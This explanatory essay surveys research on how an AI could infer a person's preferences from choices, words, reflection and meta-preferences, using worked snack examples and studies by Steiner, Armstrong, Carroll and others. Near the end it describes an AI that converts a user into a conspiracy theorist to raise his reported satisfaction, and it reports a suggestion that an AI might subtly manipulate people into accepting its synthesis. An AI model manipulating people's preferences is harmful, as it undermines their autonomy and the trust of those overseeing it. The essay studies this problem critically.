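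The same experiences can also change a person differently depending on which comes first. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, and begins to read Seneca. If they had met someone else that year, they might have ended up with different values. Carlsmith thinks idealized reflection could depend on accidents in the same way, even if the person eventually reads every book and meets everybody.

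Suppose Ana spends her week of reflection reading two books, one about nutrition and the other a memoir by a cook who gave up dieting and was happier for it. Let h be the share of evenings on which she would want fruit, starting at 0.5. The nutrition book moves h towards 1, and the memoir moves it towards 0. Each book moves h half of the remaining distance if she is undecided or already leans towards its message, but only a tenth if she leans the other way, because she then reads more critically.

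| | Nutrition book first | Memoir first |
|---|---|---|
| h after the first book | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| h after both books | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| Order for the week | 5 fruit, 2 crisps | 2 fruit, 5 crisps |
| h after rereading both many times in the same order | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Order for the week | 6 fruit, 1 crisps | 1 fruit, 6 crisps |

Both Anas have read the same pages and know the same facts. Only the first Ana reaches the verdict stipulated in the invented case, and nothing in the books makes her the ideal one. More time widens the difference, because each rereading strengthens the leaning she got from her first book.

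If the books only reported evidence about whether fruit lowers blood pressure, Ana could read them in any order and reach the same conclusion, because she could multiply her initial odds by the strength of each piece of evidence. The order can affect her conclusion when a book changes what she cares about or how she reads the next one. A designer could forbid such changes during the reflection, but that would also rule out much of what people mean by reflecting on their values.

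The designer might instead ask Ana which book should come first. She may have no settled view, or one that depends on her mood that morning, and her present preference about how to reflect could itself be a mistake. Asking the improved Anas would not help either, because each would recommend the order that produced her. The one who started with nutrition could say that people should know the facts before they read a moving story, and the one who started with the memoir could say that people should learn to enjoy food before they learn to worry about it. Carlsmith points out that brainwashing could earn the same endorsement from its victim, so the test is far too easy to pass.

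Yudkowsky's and Ku's proposals allow more than one outcome. Yudkowsky's AI would recognise the two verdicts as spread and hold back, while Ku's program would average them, giving three or four portions of fruit. Christiano's definition follows only one simulated person, and a participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* warned that this person's first decisions about their surroundings could shape all the later ones.

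Carlsmith does not rule out the hope that different routes of reflection would eventually lead to the same conclusions. He also suggests tolerating some disagreement among a person's plausible improved selves, because they may still have a good deal in common. For example, he expects that few of his own would want to spend their lives eating bricks. After reading each book once, both versions of Ana want at least two portions of fruit and two of crisps. An AI could order those four portions with some confidence, and only the choices for the other three evenings would depend on which book she read first.

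Even perfect agreement would not oblige the actual person to go along. When a friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that led to it. People still have to decide how to respond to what they would become. On this view, the improved Anas are advisors whom the actual Ana may consult, and an AI that worked out what they would say should tell her before acting on their advice.

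## Combining the levels as evidence of one preference

Nobody can observe what Ana would want after a week of reflection, so an AI has to infer it from what she eats, what she says and perhaps a scan of her brain. It may not need to choose between these levels if Ana has one hidden preference and each level gives a noisy measurement of it, like several imprecise thermometers in the same room. The AI could then pool the measurements, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

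Bayes' rule provides a way to do this. Let R be a reward function that Ana might have. If the different kinds of data are independent given R, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely, then

P(R | all the data) ∝ P(R) × P(choices | R) × P(words | R) × P(scan | R)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(R), the prior, is the probability the AI gave R before it had any data. The other terms are likelihoods, each of which is the probability of getting that data if R were Ana's reward function.

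Suppose the AI considers only whether Ana prefers crisps or fruit, and starts with even odds. It judges her ten evenings three times as likely if she prefers crisps as if she prefers fruit. It also assumes she would say "I prefer fruit" 80 per cent of the time if that were true and 20 per cent if it were false, so her statement favours fruit by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 3 for fruit, a probability of 4/7.

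But people may claim healthier tastes than they have. If Ana had a 40 per cent chance of saying she preferred fruit even when she preferred crisps, her statement would favour fruit by only 2 to 1. The probability that she prefers fruit would fall to 2/5, and the AI would order crisps.

The 3 to 1 figure is also an assumption. In the noisy-choice model, if Ana values one snack by 1 more than the other, choosing crisps on eight evenings and fruit on two is evidence favouring a preference for crisps by exp(6β) to 1. That is 3 to 1 if β is 0.18, but 403 to 1 if β is 1.

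| Her choices favour crisps by | Her statement favours fruit by | Probability that she prefers fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 57% |
| 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 40% |
| 403 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1% |

Ana does and says the same things in every row. The AI's assumptions about how reliable she is decide what it orders.

### Treating every signal as a choice

To use the formula, a designer needs a likelihood for each kind of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a method that works for many kinds. They treat each signal as a noisy choice from a set of options, even if nobody presented the options to the person. The designer lists what the person could have done, then specifies which AI behaviour each option stands for. In Ana's kitchen, the lists might look like this.

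| What the AI observes | Options it assumes she had | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| She picks one of two proposed orders | The two orders | The order she picked |
| She swaps crisps for pears in the basket | Every change she could have made | The basket after the swap |
| She says "buy fruit" | Everything she might have said | Any order that fits her words |
| She switches the AI off halfway through an order | Switching it off or letting it finish | The half-finished order |

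Even the state of a room can be evidence of a preference. If someone has lined up the shoes by the door, a robot can infer that they wanted them that way. The AI calculates the probability of each choice with the noisy-choice formula, using a separate β for each kind of evidence, and multiplies the probabilities.

Jeon and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficient movement against its distance from a person and a table. A designer's first attempt at the reward function worked in two settings, but many other reward functions were equally consistent with it, and some of them brought the arm too close to the person in new settings. Adding one improved movement and one comparison between two movements left only reward functions that gave the right behaviour in all four settings.

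In another simulation, the AI could ask for either a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were more informative at first, and comparisons were more informative later. The simulated people in both experiments never made mistakes, so the results show how different kinds of evidence can complement each other, but not how to weigh unreliable evidence.

A second kind of evidence helps only if it rules out reward functions that the first allows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources reduces ambiguity whenever each resolves something the other leaves open, but finds that most sources leave similar things open if the environment stays the same. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) notes that a comparison can rank courses of action from different starting points,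 while a demonstration shows only that one course of action is at least as good as others from the same starting point. Ana's snacks may never reveal that she loves sunny evenings, but the AI could ask whether she would rather have a sunny evening with fruit or a wet one with crisps.

### When the AI misjudges a source

Later work showed that β affects which kind of evidence is most informative. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that researchers often set β to 1, or another fixed value, for every kind of evidence. They found that when people choose very noisily, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even if people are equally noisy at both, so demonstrations are not always the best place to start. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of possible actions, many of which reveal little,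 whereas the AI can select two informative options for a comparison.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose fruit is worth 1 more to Ana than crisps, but she takes crisps by mistake. Under the true reward function, that choice has a probability of 27 per cent if β is 1, but only 0.7 per cent if β is 5. An AI that overestimates her reliability could nearly rule out the true reward function after a couple of such mistakes. They therefore recommend choosing a lower β when in doubt. This is good advice for a single source, but when two sources conflict, giving one less weight gives the other more influence, so an AI that assumes a low β for Ana's choices will base the order on what she says.

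*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to apply the Bayesian formula to larger problems. It learns one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and signals to stop. Using all four gave the best overall results in six simulated tasks, although demonstrations alone did better in two of them.

They then gave the method wrong assumptions about one source at a time. In two small grid worlds, the method kept at least 90 per cent of its score when the wrong assumptions were about comparisons, ratings or stops. When it underestimated the noise in demonstrations, it kept only 38 per cent in one world and 50 per cent in the other. Good sources can therefore sometimes make up for a bad one.

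Baur and colleagues' method requires the designer to set or estimate how noisy each kind of feedback is, and those noise levels determine how much weight each kind gets, although the paper presents the method as removing the need to choose weights. The simulated feedback also came from a single known reward function, so the experiments could not test what happens when no single preference lies behind the data.

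The AI can also be wrong about a person's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, fuller bag will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, some such mistakes did no harm on average, but the worst led the robot to believe the opposite of the truth. The risk was greatest when the person had never considered the best option.

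### Counting the same error twice

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose a scan also points to crisps, and the decoder is right 61.3 per cent of the time, as in the snack experiment. That favours crisps by about 1.6 to 1 and lowers the probability of fruit from 57 to 46 per cent, making crisps the more likely preference. But a decoder trained on her choices may share their errors, such as the influence of the packet, and the AI would then count the same error twice. If the packet was on the table every time, her ten evenings are not independent measurements either.

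Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used data from millions of Twitter users to estimate whether a user valued a notification. They treated this as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and clicks, replies and other behaviour as evidence of it. When they assumed that the behaviours were independent, given whether the user valued the notification, most of the probabilities came out negative. Their model gave sensible answers only once they included connections between behaviours, such as people often opening a notification before deciding that they wanted to see fewer like it.

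Choosing which kind of feedback to give can also break independence. Jeon and colleagues describe a person who can redirect or switch off a robot heading for lava. Switching it off suggests that none of the available corrections would have avoided the lava. In simulations, a robot that took this into account learned more, but it did badly if the person had not compared the two options. Similarly, if Ana cancels an order when she could have swapped one item, she may dislike the whole order, or she may not have noticed the swap button.

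### Where the reliabilities could come from

A manufacturer can test a thermometer in melting ice because the temperature of melting ice is known. To test Ana's choices or words in the same way, the AI would already have to know what she prefers.

Ghosal and colleagues get around this by assigning people their goals. Seven people pursued five reward functions on a grid, both by steering through it and by comparing routes. The researchers estimated each person's β from four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth. Using the estimated β improved the inference from steering, which was difficult because the researchers had made the grid slippery, but made little difference for the comparisons, which people found easy. Like other experiments with assigned values, this one could not measure how strongly a packet of crisps tempts Ana, or how often she says "fruit" to sound healthy.

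Another approach is to estimate the reliabilities from how often the sources agree. Suppose the AI has Ana's choices, words and scans for many pairs of foods. If each source has a fixed accuracy and their errors are independent, then for any two sources

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2 × accuracy of one − 1) × (2 × accuracy of the other − 1)

Three sources give three equations, which are enough to find the three accuracies. If choices and scans agree on 70 per cent of the pairs, choices and words on 60 per cent, and words and scans on 55 per cent, then choices are right 95 per cent of the time, scans 72 per cent and words 61 per cent.

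Choices come out as accurate here because the scans agree with them, as we would expect if researchers had trained the decoder on choices. If the AI replaced the scans with a second questionnaire, Ana's words might come out as the most accurate source. The equations also have a second solution, in which every source is wrong as often as it was right in the first. The AI can exclude this solution only by assuming that people mostly choose and say what they prefer.

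Milli and colleagues instead assumed that nobody who clicked "See less often" on a Twitter notification valued it. This "anchor" fixed the reliability of one behaviour and, with a few other assumptions, let them estimate what the other behaviours showed. If the probability that the user valued a notification was assumed to start at 50 per cent, a click on the notification itself raised it to 65 per cent, and a reply raised it to 93 per cent.

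The anchor helps to define what "value" means in the model, so choosing one is a normative decision. Marking a tweet as a favourite is an imperfect anchor, because people also do it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Ana's AI might take as its anchor that she never wants a food she has complained about, or that she never wants one she has let spoil. These anchors could lead the AI to treat her words as more or less reliable, and so to infer different hidden preferences.

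Milli and colleagues suggest several ways to check a measure when there is no agreed standard to compare it with. Designers could interview users about why they behave as they do, compare the measure with survey answers, and see whether more people complain or leave once the system relies on it. These checks could expose a bad measure, but if the checks disagreed, someone would still have to decide which to believe.

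### Noisy readings or different preferences

If two equally good thermometers in the same room read 18 and 22 degrees, the best estimate is 20. If they are in different rooms, both may be right, and 20 may not be the temperature of either room. Ana's choices and words could likewise be accurate readings of two different preferences, a taste for crisps in the evening and a settled wish to eat more fruit.

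Treating one source as less reliable would not solve this problem. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of social media, users have an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and a longer visit is sometimes evidence of benefit and sometimes of harm.

More data does not necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose Ana's AI observes ten times as many evenings, with her choices in the same proportions, and treats ten repetitions of her statement as independent. If it assumes each statement favours fruit by 4 to 1, the odds for fruit become (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. If it assumes only 2 to 1, the probability is below 2 per cent. Her words and choices conflict as much as before, but the AI is now nearly certain of her preference, and which preference it infers depends on how strongly it assumes her statements favour fruit.

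Such a persistent conflict is unlikely to be random noise, but it could come from a systematic error, such as the pull of the packet, or from two different preferences. A designer cannot tell which from the data alone, for the same reason that they cannot separate Ana's wants from her mistakes.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, discuss a similar case where Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. If an AI confidently infers one reward function from what she says and a conflicting one from what she eats, at least one must be wrong. Every candidate for her true reward function then makes one of the two inferred functions very unlikely, so combining them with Bayes' rule may give a meaningless result. They think the AI should instead become less certain about what Alice wants.

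Their method simulates behaviour that follows one of two inferred reward functions some of the time and the other the rest, in many proportions. For each mixture, it then finds a reward function that explains the behaviour. They prove that following any of these new reward functions is no worse for the person than following the worse of the two original ones.

They tested the method in a simulated kitchen, where a robot can turn flour into dough and then dough into either cake or toast. If one source indicates that the person wants cake and the other indicates toast, the robot can make dough, which both need, and then wait. But pasta needs flour, so if both sources might be wrong and the person might want pasta, the robot should leave the flour alone. No method they tried could both act on what the sources agreed on and guard against both being wrong.

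Waiting makes the most sense if the AI can then ask the person. In another of their examples, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually preferred cheaper ones. Her assistant should check with her before booking.

### Letting people edit the inferences

People may find it easier to correct a specific inference than to describe their preferences from scratch. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) built a system that states what it infers from a person's choices in sentences the person can edit.

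The system must first identify which features of the options might matter. A student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably liked its small classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet, but a standard model could attribute the choice to either. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model list reasons for choosing each of many options, then condensed these into ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. These dimensions alone predicted people's choices better than ten random ones did, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

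About 450 people took part in each of the two studies, and each made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could accept or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale. The system then looked for the weights θ on the ten dimensions that made this total as small as possible:

misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × |θ|² + (μ/2) × |θ − θ̄|²

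Here θ̄ is the set of weights implied by the person's edits. The parameter λ sets the penalty on large weights, and μ sets how strongly the edits affect the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues call μ a "trust ratio" between feedback and choices.

Suppose Ana's case has one dimension, crisps versus fruit, and λ is negligible. Her choices alone put crisps ahead by 1.39. Suppose also that her edits favour fruit. The system rescales them to the same size as her choices, so they put fruit ahead by 1.39. The combined estimate puts crisps ahead by 0.47 when μ is 1, and fruit ahead by 0.53 when μ is 5. The order changes when μ is about 2.2.

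The table shows how much the edits improved predictions of choices that the system had not used to fit the weights.

| What people could do | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (no reliable effect) |
| Change their strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. In both studies, people also preferred summaries of their preferences that took their edits into account. Even the group that accepted or removed inferences about films preferred these summaries, although its edits did not improve the predictions. They may simply have liked seeing their own corrections, or the edits may have captured something about the films they wanted to like that their choices did not show.

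The accuracy scores do not show which of these explanations is right, because they measure only how well the system predicts choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues also used this measure to choose μ, which sets how much people's corrections count. Suppose Ana removes "You love salty food" because she wants to eat less of it, but she keeps choosing crisps. Her edit would make the system's predictions less accurate, and if many people did the same, the researchers would select a lower μ. A higher μ might be needed if the AI were meant to follow what she wants her diet to become.

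## Letting people's views on how they are modelled decide the level

Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct an AI's inferences, but weighted those corrections by how well the resulting model predicted choices. An AI could instead ask Ana how much her corrections should count. It could also use her views on how it should model her to decide whether her snacks, her words or something else show what she wants. Steiner develops this idea over five essays in *Reducing Goodhart*. The idea follows from his earlier argument that an AI would have to learn the intentional stance from people.

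### Many models of one person

Goodhart's law is the observation that optimising a proxy tends to make it a worse measure of what it stood for. If schools do whatever raises scores on a test of 100 questions, teachers will drill pupils in those 100 answers, and the scores will stop reflecting what pupils know. In value learning, the usual worry is about optimising an AI's estimate of human values, which is a proxy for people's true values. Even a close estimate could be dangerous, because a powerful AI would seek out states of the world that score highly on it, including those where the estimate is wrong.

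Steiner rejects the assumption that people have a single set of true values. A person is a physical system that several models can fit. Before inferring what someone wants, an observer has to decide what counts as part of the person, which surroundings count as normal, and what to do when the person says different things at different times. Two observers can agree on every fact about a reluctant addict and still disagree about whether the addict wants heroin. If Steiner is right, it is a mistake to pool the levels as measurements of one preference, because no single preference underlies them.

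One reader objected that this shows only that good values are hard to infer, not that there are none. Steiner replied that he was mainly arguing against judging an AI by a unique standard. His proposal needs only the weaker claim that any procedure for finding true values already includes a choice of model, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports.

### Competent preferences

Some models of a person are still much better than others. Steiner calls a preference "competent" if attributing it to the person helps an observer predict what they do across a wide range of situations. One way to measure competence is to subtract the number of bits needed to state the model from the number it saves in describing what the person does. Over a year in which Ana eats crisps on 80 per cent of evenings, "Ana prefers crisps" saves about 101 bits. If the model takes 20 bits to state, its competence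 is about 81 bits.

The measure applies only to models that represent the person as an agent with human limitations. Otherwise the best predictor might be a physical description of Ana, and the AI might conclude that she wants to obey the laws of physics. Steiner admits that he has not specified exactly which models qualify.

A stated preference can be incompetent. For example, someone who says they prefer two bananas to one might have answered differently if they had heard the arguments in another order. Competence also differs from importance, because people can be vague about what matters most to them and consistent about trivial things.

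Competent preferences can conflict, as when someone wants both to eat bacon and to stay slim. In other cases, nearly all the evidence supports one preference. Some dolphin trainers gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of litter the animals brought from the pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the litter into smaller pieces. We can predict the trainers' behaviour far better by supposing that they wanted a clean pool than that they wanted lots of small pieces of litter, even though they rewarded each piece.

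Ana's case is harder, because the model in which the packet tempts her predicts the same choices as the one in which seeing it adds to her enjoyment. We can't use competence to choose between them unless one is much simpler.

Steiner would use Ana's meta-preferences to choose the model. He uses the term broadly, to include a person's views on how others should model them, which preferences to endorse, and how to resolve conflicts between preferences. If Ana doesn't want the sight of a packet to decide what she eats, that is a reason to use the first model. Someone who likes being tempted might ask for the second, and the two can differ without either being wrong about a hidden fact.

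Meta-preferences can also rule out a way of adding up preferences. Steiner is thinking of his day in chunks, such as an evening out, when he says he likes dancing, but of brief sensations when he says he likes the taste of sugar. An AI that counted only sensations might keep him at home eating sugar, and he would object to that way of counting as well as to the result.

### A meal that one model loves

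Every model of a person's preferences has a domain of validity, the range of situations in which it works. Newtonian mechanics, likewise, is accurate at everyday speeds but not near the speed of light. Steiner suggests that an AI could find the domain by building many models of a person and seeing where they agree about what the person wants, not just about how the person will behave.

In his example, an AI uses ten models of someone's tastes to look for the best meal. Nine models give one meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. The table adds two invented meals for comparison.

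| Meal | Mean | Median | Lowest score | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange: nine models say 2, one says 1,000 | 101.8 | 2 | 2 | −197.6 |
| Familiar: all ten say 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Divisive: nine say 8, one says −1,000 | −92.8 | 8 | −1,000 | −395.2 |

An AI that took the mean would serve the strange meal. The median avoids that mistake but picks the divisive meal, because it ignores extreme scores in both directions. Steiner favours a rule that weights pessimistic scores more heavily than optimistic ones, or one that penalises disagreement. The last two columns show simple versions of these rules, and both pick the familiar meal.

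Steiner's reason is that wild disagreement among the ten models shows that the idea of a preference is breaking down. He doesn't see the models as guesses about one true model, each with a 10 per cent chance of being right. If they were, averaging would be correct and the strange meal might be worth the risk. He doesn't want to be ecstatic under one way of modelling him and confused under other reasonable ones. This caution is itself a meta-preference, and a gambler might not share it.

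The result also depends on which models the AI includes. If it added nine slight variants of the eccentric model, ten of the nineteen models would score the strange meal at 1,000, and the median would rise to that score. Using the lowest score instead would guard against this, but a single perverse model could then rule out every good meal by scoring it low. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed model, which represents people as pursuing what they dislike, is one such model. Comparing scores also requires a common scale, and Steiner calls comparison between models an open problem.

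Steiner restates Goodhart's law as the claim that making the world extremely good according to one model of human values often makes it bad according to others. This version is more useful to a designer, who can compare models with one another but not with true values that nobody can find. However, Steiner says the comparison should especially include the models people find obvious when they reason in words. That favours the verbal level before anyone has asked Ana whether she wants that.

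### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong also thinks that someone has to construct a person's preferences, because there is no finished set to discover. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) summarises his research agenda, in which an AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results.

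The agenda starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their own mental models between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Defining preferences through mental models avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the theorem concerns behaviour. Armstrong acknowledges that calling these comparisons "preferences" is a normative assumption.

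Under his definition, most of the levels are evidence of a person's partial preferences. What people say, what they choose and what they would conclude after long reflection all tend to agree with those preferences, but people lie, they act irrationally, and their values may drift if they think for long enough. An AI given only a separate patch for each of these failures would have no guidance for a new failure. If it represented a lie as a gap between someone's words and their mental model, it could look for other gaps of the same kind.

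To find partial preferences that Ana isn't currently thinking about, the AI would work out how she would answer short hypothetical questions. Armstrong keeps the questions short because a long series could create new preferences in her. The AI would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, give each a weight and add them up. Meta-preferences would raise or lower the weights, as in this invented example.

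| Ana's partial preference | Favours | First weight | Weight after a strong meta-preference against temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoying the taste of crisps | Crisps | 3 | 3 |
| Wanting crisps on seeing the packet | Crisps | 2 | 0.5 |
| Feeling well the next day | Fruit | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | Crisps 5, fruit 4 | Crisps 3.5, fruit 4 |

If she held the meta-preference only weakly, it might reduce the second weight to 1.5, and crisps would still win by 4.5 to 4. Armstrong doesn't want a vague wish about one's character to override a strong love for a particular person.

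The synthesis removes mistakes of fact but not bad values. If someone wants to date a person only because they wrongly believe it would make them happy and respected, the AI would count happiness and respect as preferences and steer them away from that person. If someone is selfish or bigoted, the synthesis of their preferences will be too.

### Whether the result must be a utility function

Armstrong wants the process to produce a single utility function for each person at a given time, though he admits that human preferences are very far from being one. He expects them to become fixed eventually, and utility functions seem to be much more stable than other kinds of preferences when an agent can modify itself. He would therefore rather build a stable utility function now than let unstable preferences drift until they stop changing.

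Steiner doesn't require a utility function. He compares inferred values to the ideal gas law, which is useful within limits and isn't meant to explain everything. One commenter on Armstrong's agenda accepted the need for a formal synthesis but doubted that a utility function was the right form for it.

They also disagree about how much people should design by hand. Steiner points out that researchers in image recognition spent years designing features, then got better results from large models that learned their own. He expects something similar in value learning. He also worries that people's advice about how to weigh preferences would often be disastrous if an AI followed it, so more layers of such advice make him trust a system less.

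Armstrong's approach has the advantage that people could inspect it. Ana could read the table above and complain that 4 is too high for feeling well the next day, but she would have much more trouble finding a mistake in a large neural network. One reader of Steiner's criticism thought people might be harder to convince of the result if the model were inscrutable.

Neither of them has built such a system. Steiner has not formalised his proposal, because the formulas would contain terms such as "how agent-shaped a model is" that hide the hard problems. He thought language models were good at stating meta-preferences, but he was not satisfied with any proposal for using those statements to change how the model represented its user.

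### Reading the meta-preferences

An AI can't observe meta-preferences directly, just as it can't observe preferences directly. Steiner would infer them from people's words and actions, but these are two of the levels that meta-preferences are supposed to help choose between. Appealing to ideal reflection doesn't help, because its requirements are also meta-preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which Armstrong co-wrote, points this out about requirements such as full information, freedom from pressure and time to think. People also have preferences about their meta-preferences, such as a wish for them to be consistent.

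Suppose Ana says the AI should go by her words. But when it offers her two ready-made baskets, one based on her statements and the other on her past purchases, she usually takes the second. Let w be the weight the AI gives to her words, with the rest going to her choices. Her words suggest that w should be 0.9, and her choices suggest 0.2.

| How the AI updates w | If w starts at 0.9 | If w starts at 0.1 |
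|---|---|---|
| Adopts the answer from whichever level has more weight | Stays at 0.9 | Moves to 0.2 and stays there |
| Averages the two answers: new w = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) | Settles at 0.67 | Settles at 0.67 |

Under the first rule, the designer's starting assumption determines which level is used, and Ana's own meta-preferences seem to confirm it either way. Under the second, the starting assumption doesn't affect the final choice. But someone still has to choose the rule, and if the AI asked Ana which one she preferred, it would have to interpret her answer.

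Steiner accepts this circularity. He thinks some dependence on the starting point is unavoidable, since even the decision to learn from humans, instead of from the evolution that produced them, has to be made before any learning. Armstrong would fix an initial method of synthesis and let meta-preferences change it only in certain ways. Each meta-preference could refer only to those below it, which would stop "I want a simple moral system" from reinforcing itself on the grounds that it is simple. He has no full solution for preferences that refer to themselves.

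Both responses seem reasonable, and a regress is no reason to ignore what Ana says about how she wants the AI to treat her. But the designer still has to choose the AI's first way of reading her. Her meta-preferences can't settle that choice, because she can correct the first way of reading her only to the extent that it lets her corrections count.

### When every option is unfamiliar

Steiner's caution works best when a familiar option is available. In the discussion of his final essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he wrote that he would trust a good AI to examine the strangest situations and then avoid them. A reader replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want AI to invent new technologies.

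Avoiding unfamiliar situations makes sense when an AI has searched for them because one model rates them so highly. It helps less when the world changes by itself. If Ana's shop replaced crisps and fruit with foods invented last month, her AI could not avoid the unfamiliar by refusing to order, because an empty cupboard would be unfamiliar too. It could still buy small amounts and see what she thought, but a society can't always try a new technology on a small scale first.

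Armstrong's agenda has a similar rule that gives less weight to partial preferences about extreme situations. He notes that the designers would impose this penalty, and that the person might feel completely certain about those situations. Someone with firm religious views about the afterlife, for example, might reasonably ask why the AI was discounting those views.

### An AI that changes the answer

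The AI may also change the preferences and meta-preferences it is trying to learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using a version of the Markov decision process in which the person's reward function can change from step to step and the AI can influence it.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes this at first and scores the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure 100. If doing nothing scores 0, two exposures break even and three total 100. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's moment-by-moment satisfaction over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

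Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores the objections of everyone they were before |
| The person at the start | Can lock in their early preferences |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Rules out helping them to develop better preferences, and can still reward harmful influence |
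| The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Often allows the AI to do nothing useful |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Makes the AI less capable, and can still reward influence such as clickbait |
| One privileged version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version they could become, all of whom must find the AI's plan at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

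An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

The mathematics can't determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, many people would approve if the AI were introducing Bob to exercise, which he hated at first and later loved.

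Meta-preferences look like the missing information. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a recommender system should learn which changes to their preferences its users would accept. It argues against simply forbidding such changes, because users often consent to them. Bob might agree to let an AI interest him in exercise but not in conspiracy theories.

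But people's views about acceptable changes can change too. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Each request is a meta-preference about the other, and the assistant may have helped cause the second by soothing her worries about her health. Similarly, an AI that earned reward for predicting Ana's choices might persuade her that choices are the only reliable measure of what people want. She would then sincerely ask it to model her choices, which is what it was already rewarded for doing.

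Armstrong tries to prevent this by basing the synthesis on preferences from a short period and on questions that hardly affect the person. But he foresees that people may reject the result just because a machine produced it, and suggests involving them in the process. He also wonders whether, if the result were clearly safe, designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less. The manipulation would also undermine any claim that the AI modelled people as they wanted, since the AI itself would have produced their approval.

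Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat an AI's influence on preferences as something to regulate, because they think no AI can avoid it. They describe preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Interaction with an AI can change any layer, and even asking about a preference can affect it. They see no obvious reason to treat one layer as the authority.

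They propose five constraints on what an AI may do to a person over time.

- It should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- The person should not regret the outcome when looking back from the end.
- It should limit how far and how fast it shifts the person's preferences.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

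The second constraint would not protect Bob by itself, because once he was a conspiracy theorist he would endorse what had happened. The third constraint covers such cases by comparing the person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline. It limits both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps. Suppose Ana would choose fruit on 20 per cent of evenings without the AI and on 25 per cent with it. If the gap is counted monthly, it adds 5 points each month, so a limit of 50 points on the sum is reached after ten months even if her preferences don't change after the first month. A designer who wanted to allow lasting improvements would need a higher limit or a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system the baseline might be a human tutor.

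They call these constraints meta-preferences, but they chose the five themselves instead of learning them from users. They acknowledge that the constraints reflect normative choices and that other sets are possible. Fixed constraints protect Ana, because an AI can't talk her out of a limit that doesn't depend on her opinion. But she can't remove the limit either, even if she would like an AI to change her habits quickly.

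### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences should be the target at all. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that preferences change and conflict too much to be a coherent target for a general-purpose assistant. In their view, an AI should instead follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them.

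They think developers already do something like this. When raters compare a chatbot's answers, they usually judge which is more helpful or truthful rather than which they would most like to read. Their choices are data about a standard of good assistance, even though developers describe the method as alignment with human preferences.

For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what someone wants. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It respects the values behind a request, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people.

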